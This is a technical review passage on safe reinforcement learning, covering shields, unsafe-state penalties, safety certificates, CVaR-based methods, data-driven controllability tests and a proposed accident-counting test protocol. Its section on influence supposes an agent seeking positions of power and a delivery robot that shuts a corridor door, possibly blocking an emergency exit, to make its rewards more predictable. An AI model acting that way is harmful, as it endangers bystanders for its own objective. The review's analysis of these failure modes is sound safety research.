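| | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures, pre-shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Treasures, post-shield (robustness) | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
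| Treasures, post-shield (controllability) | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Interventions, pre-shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |
| Interventions, post-shield (robustness) | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Interventions, post-shield (controllability) | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |

Delay hampered the robot with every shield, because it had to keep further away from where it had last seen the child. At delays of up to two steps, the shield that maximized controllability intervened 6% to 11% less often than the one that maximized robustness, but not at three steps. The two shields usually picked the same replacement action. Both pick only from actions that are safe under the worst-case calculation, so the choice between them affects how smoothly the robot moves but not whether it is safe.

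Cano Córdoba also tested shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with delays of up to 1.5 seconds. These shields did not use the controllability value to pick replacements, so the results concern only the worst-case calculation. In one scenario, two cars approached an intersection, and in the other, a car approached pedestrians at a crosswalk. The shields prevented collisions in all the intersection tests, and the car never violated the safety rule for pedestrians. With longer delays, the shields braked earlier and often switched on and off, because they prepared for dangerous moves that the other car then did not make.

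This approach requires a model that includes every move the environment might make, and an upper limit on the delay. The model for the driving tests used deliberately high estimates of acceleration and low estimates of braking power. Because the model rounded positions and speeds, the car occasionally entered states for which the shield had no safe action, though this caused no violations in the tests. Computing the shield also takes much longer as the delay grows. For the intersection, it took 1.5 seconds without a delay and 167 seconds with a delay of three steps.

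### How large the penalty for an unsafe state must be

A designer can penalize unsafe states with a low reward instead of blocking actions, so that the agent learns to avoid those states. If the penalty is too small, the agent may accept a crash to save time, and if it is too large, learning slows down. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a penalty from two properties of the environment.

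They call one of these the degree of controllability. It measures how far the agent's actions affect its chance of ending up safe. For any two different policies, one finds the state in which their chances of ending safely differ most and records the difference. The degree of controllability, written κ here to distinguish it from C, is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. The other property is the diameter D, the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. If rewards elsewhere range from R_min to R_max, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be just below

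(R_min − R_max) × D/κ,

or just below R_min if that is lower.

Their example is a small chain in which a robot can move to an unsafe cell one step away or pass through a middle cell to a goal two steps away. Each step normally earns −1, and R_max is 0. If the robot's moves always succeed, κ is 1 and D is 2, so the formula gives −2. This is exactly right because the route to the goal has a return of −2, so the robot prefers it only if entering the unsafe cell earns less than that.

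Now suppose each move fails 25% of the time. A failed first move takes the robot to the other cell, and a failed move from the middle cell leaves it there. The robot ends safely 75% of the time if it heads for the goal and 25% of the time if it heads for the unsafe cell. κ is therefore 0.5, D is still 2, and the formula gives −4. Calculating the returns directly shows that any reward below about −2.33 would be enough. If moves fail 40% of the time, the formula gives −10, but any reward below about −2.67 would be enough. In both cases the formula gives a lower reward than necessary, although the paper presents it as the exact limit.

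Even with the right penalty, the agent can only be as safe as the environment allows. With a 25% failure rate, the best policy in this example still ends in the unsafe cell a quarter of the time.

The definition of κ also fails when two policies are equally safe, such as walking around a table on the left or on the right, because the smallest difference is then 0 and the formula divides by zero. Taken literally, the definition rules out most realistic environments. The practical algorithm leaves κ out and sets the penalty to the lowest value estimate the agent has had so far minus the highest. An agent whose estimates have ranged from −12 to 8 therefore gets a penalty of −20 for entering an unsafe state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the penalty to grow in noisy environments, because accidents lower the value estimates.

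This algorithm needs no model of the dynamics, but the theory behind it assumes that episodes end at a goal or an unsafe state and that rewards are not discounted. The agent must also recognize an unsafe state once it enters one, and it learns to avoid such states by entering some of them.

### Value functions as safety certificates

An agent without a model can also learn to estimate recoverability itself. Tan and colleagues train a value function on a reward that is 1 for each step that ends outside the unsafe states and 0 for a step that enters one. Entering an unsafe state also ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state from which the agent can stay safe forever has a value of 100. In the six-cell example, cells 1 to 3 would have a value of 100, cell 4 a value of 1 and cell 5 a value of 0.

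If the agent can delay an unavoidable crash for at most ten rewarded steps, the value of an irrecoverable state is at most about 9.6. A threshold of 50 then separates safe states from irrecoverable ones, even if the learned values are wrong by up to about 40. Before taking an action, the agent checks whether that action's estimated value is at least 50. If it isn't, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value instead.

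The test relies on the assumption that irrecoverable states lead to a crash fairly soon. If a crash is unavoidable but still 70 rewarded steps away, the state is worth just over 50 and passes the test. A slow, heavy ship might often be in such a state. The designer can raise the threshold, but then smaller errors in the learned values are enough to cause mistakes.

Tan and colleagues treat the value minus the threshold as a control barrier function, a kind of safety certificate from control theory. This function must be negative in every unsafe state. Wherever it is zero or positive, some action must keep it from falling by more than a fixed fraction in one step. If both conditions hold everywhere, the agent can stay safe indefinitely by checking only one step ahead.

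A test on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, measured the proportion of sampled states in which a learned certificate met the conditions. A low TD error did not reliably indicate a high proportion. A network with extra training on states known to be unsafe had an average TD error of 0.96 and met the conditions in 60% of states, while a network that limited its outputs to the possible range of values had an average error of 2.09 but met them in 75%. A network with both features performed best overall, but it still did not prevent every failure when used to filter random actions.

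The certificates for three simulated walking robots were trained entirely on recorded data, so training caused no further falls. On two of the three robots, recordings of random actions worked better than recordings of skilled walking, probably because the certificates were then used to filter random actions. On a real robot, someone would first have to collect recordings that include falls.

The theory assumes deterministic dynamics, a limit on how long an unavoidable crash can take to happen, and learned values that are close enough to the true ones in every state. Checking a sample of states can provide evidence for the last assumption but can't prove it.

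### Safety conditions under noise

With noise, there may be no completely safe action, so the designer has to decide how much risk to accept. One option in Cano Córdoba's thesis is a probabilistic shield, which calculates the agent's chance of avoiding unsafe states if the agent takes a given action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this chance is at least a fraction λ of the highest chance that any available action gives.

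An agent can pass this test at every step and still be almost certain to fail. Suppose a careful action nearly always avoids a pit, while a risky one leads to the pit 10% of the time and otherwise back to the start. With λ = 0.9, the shield allows the risky action, because the agent could take the careful one next time. But an agent that always takes the risky action has an 88% chance of falling within 20 steps. The thesis uses a similar example to show that the shield's local test doesn't guarantee overall safety.

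In *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023) instead look for a set of safe states that the agent is unlikely to leave. If the chance of leaving is at most q at every step, the chance of staying inside for K steps is at least (1 − q)ᴷ. Over 1,000 steps, a q of 0.1% guarantees only a 37% chance of staying inside. To guarantee 99%, q would have to be about 0.001%.

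To find such a set, they train a backup policy to minimize the expected discounted cost V, where unsafe states have a high immediate cost. The set contains all states in which V is below an outer limit, chosen so that none of them is unsafe. From every state in the set, the next state must also satisfy

(1/β) log E[exp(βV)] ≤ inner limit,

where the inner limit is lower than the outer one. This is the entropic risk measure from the section on training, applied to costs, and a higher β gives more weight to bad outcomes.

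The condition limits q because the exponential gives high costs much more weight. Suppose the outer limit is 10 and the inner limit is 6. Any outcome above 10 counts for more than exp(10β) in an average that is at most exp(6β), so the probability of exceeding 10 is at most exp(−4β). This is 1.8% with β = 1 and 0.034% with β = 2, and the latter guarantees about a 72% chance of staying in the set for 1,000 steps. A higher β gives a stronger guarantee, but fewer policies satisfy the condition.

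When the agent is in use, a filter picks the action closest to the intended one that meets the condition. The dynamics can be unknown, but the designer needs a probability distribution over what they might be, for example from an ensemble of models. Lederer and colleagues also assume that under some policy the costs fall quickly enough, which requires the agent to have enough control over the system. They consider these assumptions mild, but the need for a distribution seems demanding in an unfamiliar environment. If the distribution gives too little weight to the true dynamics, the calculated probabilities can be far too optimistic.

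### Controllability tests from recorded data

Control engineers can test from recorded data alone whether a system is controllable in their sense, meaning that inputs can take it from any state to any other.

The test is fairly simple for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the input. *Data-driven Analysis of T-Product-based Dynamical Systems* (2024) explains that data are informative for controllability if every system that fits them is controllable. Suppose the state is a single number, and a recording shows it going from 1 to 2 and later from 2 to 4. The state may double at each step regardless of the input, so the recording does not show that the input has any effect. If the second transition goes from 2 to 3 instead, no single multiplier explains both, so the input must have an effect and the system is controllable. For systems with several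 variables, the test is whether a matrix built from the data has full rank.

This conclusion assumes there is no noise, because noise could also explain why the second transition ended at 3. Many methods for controlling a system directly from data do not test controllability. They rely on a result that holds only for noise-free linear systems already known to be controllable, as *Data-driven predictive control of nonlinear systems using weighted regularization* (2026) points out.

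Testing a linear approximation of a nonlinear system can also give misleading results. In an example from *Stability Guarantees for Data-Driven Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026), the approximation has seven variables, and the input can affect only two of them. The approximation leaves out the links to the other five, so a failed test is only weak evidence about the real system.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Controllability Test for Nonlinear Datatic Systems*, propose a controllability test for nonlinear systems described by data, which they call "datatic" systems. One recorded transition rarely ends exactly where another begins, so the test only requires the system to get within a distance ε of a target. The test also assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, which means that when two states receive the same input, the distance between their next states is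 at most L times the distance between the original states.

The test works backwards from the target, like the calculation on the line of cells. Suppose every state within 0.05 of the target counts as a success, and a recorded transition ends 0.01 from the target. A transition from a nearby starting state can then end up to 0.04 from the recorded endpoint and still succeed. If L is 1.25, every state within 0.04/1.25 = 0.032 of the recorded starting state also succeeds. The algorithm looks for transitions that end in this new region and repeats the process. When L is above 1, the regions tend to shrink, so long routes require dense data. With L at 1.25, the radius would fall from 0.05 to about 0.005 after ten steps even if every transition ended exactly at the centre of the next region.

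Yang and colleagues tested this on a mass on a spring, an oscillator and an electronic circuit, using 5,000 recorded transitions for each. The circuit has two stable resting points, and the test correctly found that about 30% of states lead to one and 70% to the other. For the spring, they estimated L as 0.98, but the true value is 1.021. They consider the error acceptable, but this underestimate makes the regions grow when they should shrink. After 50 steps a region could be almost eight times too wide, so the guarantee depends on not underestimating L.

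Even with the input removed from the spring system, every recorded state counted as controllable with respect to the resting point, because friction brings the mass there anyway. The test therefore shows that the system can reach a target, but not that the agent's actions affect whether it does. It also doesn't check whether the system passes through dangerous states on the way.

A designer could adapt the test to recoverability by choosing a target region where the agent can safely remain, such as a parking space, and rejecting any region that overlaps an unsafe state. If the dynamics are deterministic and L is not too low, every state the test finds would then have a safe route to the target. A cautious agent would have to avoid all other states, whether they are irrecoverable or the data are just too sparse for the test to find them.

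Later work extends data-driven tests to other kinds of systems. *Data-Driven Analysis and Predictive Control of Descriptor Systems* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for systems that must also satisfy fixed equations, such as the flow balances in a water network. *Data-Driven Control in Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (2026) covers systems whose state is a whole function, such as the temperature along a rod. These tests use recorded inputs and outputs, so they do not need sensors that measure the full state.

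## Checking whether the agent became safer

An agent trained with a controllability bonus may have smaller TD errors and steadier returns but just as many accidents as one trained without it. To find out whether the bonus made the agent safer, a tester has to define accidents without reference to TD errors and count them for agents trained with and without the bonus. The test also has to include the known cases in which a controllable state is dangerous or a hard-to-control state is safe.

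### Danger the agent can predict

The grid world mentioned in the first section comes from Geibel and Wysotzki's *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005). It has 6 by 6 cells, with error cells along two edges, one goal beside them and another in the opposite corner. The agent sometimes slips. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal, and entering an error cell ends the episode without a penalty.

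Judging safety only by the variance of the return can make a policy that almost always fails look safer than one that usually succeeds. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for ending in an error cell, without discounting. A policy that reaches the goal 90% of the time and otherwise ends in an error cell has a return variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A policy that heads straight for the error cells earns 0 almost every time, so its variance is close to 0.

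Gehring and Precup's rule chooses actions by their value Q as well as their controllability, which is weighted by ω. With a moderate ω, the agent still avoids the error cells because it would lose too much reward by going there. Heading for the goal is worth 0.9, and going to the error cells is worth 0. If a single step decides the outcome, heading for the goal has a mean absolute TD error of 0.18 and going to the error cells has none, so the agent prefers the goal unless ω is above 5.

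However, Q does not always provide this protection. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, the highest-value policy earned 0.46 on average and the lowest-risk policy earned 0.442. The highest-value policy exceeded a 13% risk limit in two cells where the lowest-risk policy did not. Discounting makes the nearer goal more attractive, even though it is next to the error cells.

Q can even be higher for an accident than for reaching the goal if the agent loses points at every step. At 1 point per step, a goal 20 steps away is worth −20, while a pit three steps away that ends the episode without a further penalty is worth −3. Falling into the pit is also perfectly predictable, so controllability gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

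Controllability gives no protection when the reward leaves out the harm. In a second task, Geibel and Wysotzki's agent controlled the outflow of a chemical tank for 16 time steps. The tank level had to stay between 0.25 and 0.75, but the reward depended only on how close the outflow was to 0.8. An agent that always chooses 0.8 gets the highest possible return, and all its TD errors are 0. But with the paper's figures for the inflow, the average level reaches 0.74 after four steps, and the level is then above the limit in about 30% of runs.

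On this task, Geibel and Wysotzki tried an earlier method that gives more weight to TD errors when outcomes are worse than expected. Changing its risk setting had no effect on the result. Their own algorithm estimates the probability of an error separately from the return. With this probability limited to 10%, the policy had an average total squared deviation of 0.02, equivalent to an outflow that is off by about 0.035 at every step. So a much safer policy was available with little loss in performance, but the TD errors did not reveal it.

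A designer could add a penalty for violations, which would affect both Q and the TD errors. Geibel and Wysotzki show that, with suitable discounting, a penalty can have the same effect as their method. In the grid, the equivalent penalty would be about 1.6 points. But they object that the designer can't tell from a penalty how likely an accident is, and that it seems wrong to include an explosion in a plant's return when human lives are at stake.

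### Good surprises and one-sided measures

Unexpectedly good outcomes also lower an action's controllability. Two gambles from the section on training both have a mean absolute TD error of 1.98. One usually wins 1 point but loses 99 in 1% of cases. The other usually loses 1 point but wins 99 in 1% of cases, and few people would call it dangerous.

Counting only the negative TD errors doesn't separate the two gambles if the measure uses absolute errors. When the values are exact, TD errors average 0, so the negative errors add up to as much as the positive ones. Leaving out the positive errors therefore halves the measure for every action, and both gambles score 0.99. Squaring the negative errors does separate them, with an average of about 98 for the first gamble and 1 for the second.

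Another option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. For the first gamble, the worst 10% consists of the 1% of cases that lose 99 points and another 9% that win 1 point, so the average is −9. For the second gamble it is −1.

The designer has to choose how many outcomes to include, and the extreme choice is to consider only the worst one. García and Fernández reproduce an example in which one policy earns about 311 points on average but only 44 at worst, while another always earns about 310. Giving up about 1 point to avoid the bad outcome seems sensible. But in Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, any policy might slip into an error cell, so the worst outcome is the same for all of them.

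CVaR is also less informative than the probability of an accident when the accident either happens or does not. If an agent crashes in 10% of episodes, its worst 10% are all crashes, just as they are for an agent that always crashes. CVaR is more useful when some bad episodes are worse than others.

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) applies CVaR to costs instead of rewards. Its algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, limits the average cost of the worst episodes. The paper uses an example to show the problem with limiting the average over all episodes. An agent can move or stay put on each of two steps. Each move earns 1 point and costs 1, and the limit on the total cost is 1.95. An agent that moves 90% of the time has an average cost of 1.8, but it exceeds the limit by moving twice in 81% of episodes.

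The algorithm was tested in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Each step in a hazard added a cost of 1, and the limit was 15 per episode. The table shows results from 300 test episodes in one task, 100 for each of three training runs. SAC is the ordinary algorithm without a cost limit, and SAC-Lagrangian and CPO limit the average cost.

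| Agent | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| WCSAC, limit on the worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, limit on the worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, limit on the worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the cost limit on average, but nearly all of its cost came from the worst 10% of episodes. Those episodes had much higher costs than the worst episodes of the agent with no limit. The strictest version of WCSAC kept the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes below 15, but it had the lowest return in the table.

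WCSAC estimates the mean and variance of the total cost and assumes a normal distribution, so its estimate of the average cost in the worst 10% of outcomes is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. When the cost estimates are exact, its variance equation is the one from the section on estimation, with costs in place of rewards. A designer who has a cost signal can therefore use the TD errors of the predicted cost to measure uncertainty about danger specifically.

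However, the normal distribution fits rare accidents poorly. If an episode has a cost of 100 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The formula gives about 63 for the worst 10%, but the correct figure is 100. Quantile regression avoids assuming a normal distribution by estimating many points of the cost distribution. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) combines it with CVaR. In simulations, a mobile robot using this method reached its goal more often and had fewer collisions than it did with methods that ignore risk.

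### What the published tests measured

The experiments on controllability provide little direct evidence about accidents. In the grid worlds used by Gehring and Precup and by Jain and colleagues, the noisy patches have the same average reward as ordinary cells. "Unsafe" therefore means only noisy, and an agent that avoids the patches gives up almost no reward. In Jain and colleagues' grid, an agent that takes a two-step detour loses at most about 1 point.

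These tests show that the agent can find noise and walk around it, but they cannot show whether it would avoid a predictable hazard or how much reward it would give up to avoid harmless noise.

Jain and colleagues define safety as preventing undesirable behaviour, in particular by reducing visits to undesirable states during learning. However, their map of how often the agent visited each cell comes from 80 test trials after training. It is evidence about the trained policy but doesn't show how often the agent entered the frozen cells while learning.

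The Atari results are game scores, which combine successes and failures. An agent can raise its score by collecting more points per life, without dying less often. CartPole is more informative, because a higher return there means the agent avoided failure for longer.

Gehring and Precup report flight times for the helicopter, not crash counts. If every flight ends in a crash, doubling the average flight time halves the crashes per hour but leaves the crashes per flight unchanged. A flight could also end because the helicopter drifted away, which might be much less serious than a crash. Counting the two separately would have made the results easier to interpret.

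### Influence over other people

An agent that is good at keeping itself safe may still endanger others. If the designer rewards influence, as considered in the section on measures, the agent may seek positions from which it can do more harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses the opposite approach, penalizing empowerment. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, but it has more if it also has the key, because it can soon affect the world outside.

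"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also explains why simply penalizing empowerment would not quite work. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its environment rather than how much its actions matter, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes adds at most 1 bit. The penalty could also have perverse effects, such as an agent destroying a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

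The proposal also conflicts with using influence to protect against falls and skids. A forklift with bad brakes has less empowerment than one with good brakes, but it is more dangerous to the people around it. A designer could measure the agent's influence over its own position and speed separately from its influence over people and their property, and penalize only the second. This would help in some cases, but a forklift's control over its own steering also gives it the ability to hit people.

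Penalizing TD errors can also endanger others, because people are often the least predictable part of an environment. Suppose a delivery robot has a look-ahead controllability of −3 when people walk through its corridor and 0 when the corridor door is shut. If the robot loses 1 point for shutting the door, it will still shut it whenever ω is above 1/3. Its deliveries are then more predictable, but it may have blocked an emergency exit.

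### A test protocol

The test first requires an environment where noise and danger vary independently. For example, a tester could build a grid with four kinds of patch, each with the same average reward as an ordinary step, −1. The figures for C below assume exact values and no exploration.

| Patch | Reward for leaving a cell | Accidents | C | Average of the worst 10% of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
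| Symmetric noise | Between −12 and 10, all equally likely | Never | −5.5 | −10.9 |
| Lucky noise | −2, but +98 in 1% of cases | Never | −1.98 | −2 |
| Rare accident | 0, but −100 in 1% of cases | 1% of the time | −1.98 | −10 |
| Damage missing from the reward | −1 | Every time | 0 | −1 |

C gives an agent the most reason to avoid the symmetric noise and no reason to avoid the damage. It also treats the lucky noise and the rare accident alike. The average of the worst 10% distinguishes those two, but neither measure reflects the damage, which requires a separate cost signal. The published grid worlds contain only patches of symmetric noise. The tester should also vary the length of the detour around each patch to measure how much return the agent gives up to avoid it.

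The tester should count accidents during training as well as afterwards, because Gehring and Precup's rule is supposed to protect the agent while it learns. Yang, Simão and colleagues report a cost rate, the average cost per step so far, and found that the more cautious versions of WCSAC caused fewer violations during training. But Kushwaha and colleagues point out that exceeding a robot's torque limit even once can cause irreversible damage. When one violation can do this much harm, the number of episodes with at least one violation is more informative than the total cost.

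Measuring a low accident rate takes many test episodes. If an agent has no accidents in 100 episodes, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 episodes without an accident. Detecting a reduction from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 4,700 episodes per agent. Running this many episodes is realistic in a simulator but rarely on a real robot.

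The tester should try a wide range of values of ω, including 0, because the best value varies widely between tasks. The tester should then evaluate the chosen value on new training runs, because the highest score tends to overstate performance. If five values were equally good, the highest of their scores would exceed their true performance by about 1.16 standard errors on average.

A comparison with a constrained method can show whether controllability is useful when the designer can define a cost. The agent that uses controllability should not receive the cost signal, but the tester can use that signal to count violations. Because an agent that stands still rarely has accidents, the two methods should be compared at similar returns. The tester can do this by plotting accidents against return for many values of ω and many cost limits. Geibel and Wysotzki similarly tried many weights on the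 return and picked the policy with the highest return among those that met the risk limit.

Results for each training run are also necessary. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) compares WCSAC with OQ-SAC on four simulated locomotion tasks. For each training run, it checks whether the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes stays within a limit of 25. WCSAC met the limit in every run on two tasks, and OQ-SAC did so on three. On the fourth task, four of five OQ-SAC runs met the limit and the other averaged 28.3. Most of these results come from only three runs per method, and the worst 10% of 100 test episodes is only ten episodes.

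Finally, the tester should record C before every action and compare it with the accidents that follow. A simple summary is the probability that C was lower before a randomly chosen accident than before a randomly chosen safe step. A value of 0.5 means C provides no warning, and a value of 1 means it always does. The tester should calculate this at several points, such as one, five and ten steps before the accident, because a warning is useless if the agent can no longer recover.

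This comparison should use an agent with ω = 0, because an agent that avoids states where C is low will have few accidents there even if those states are dangerous, and C will look like a poor predictor. It is also worth checking whether C predicts accidents better than simpler measures, such as the agent's speed or the number of times it has visited a state. Neither Gehring and Precup nor Jain and colleagues report how C relates to accidents.

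Existing benchmarks can support much of this protocol. Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, record costs separately from rewards, which suits them to counting violations and comparing agents with constrained methods. Kushwaha and colleagues also name AI Safety Gridworlds and SafeLife, which test whether an agent avoids side effects and so are better suited to predictable harm that the reward leaves out. A tester would still have to add harmless noise where a benchmark lacks it. Recent studies already follow parts of the protocol. Enwerem and colleagues compare collisions as well as goals reached, and *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* checks the worst episodes of each training run.
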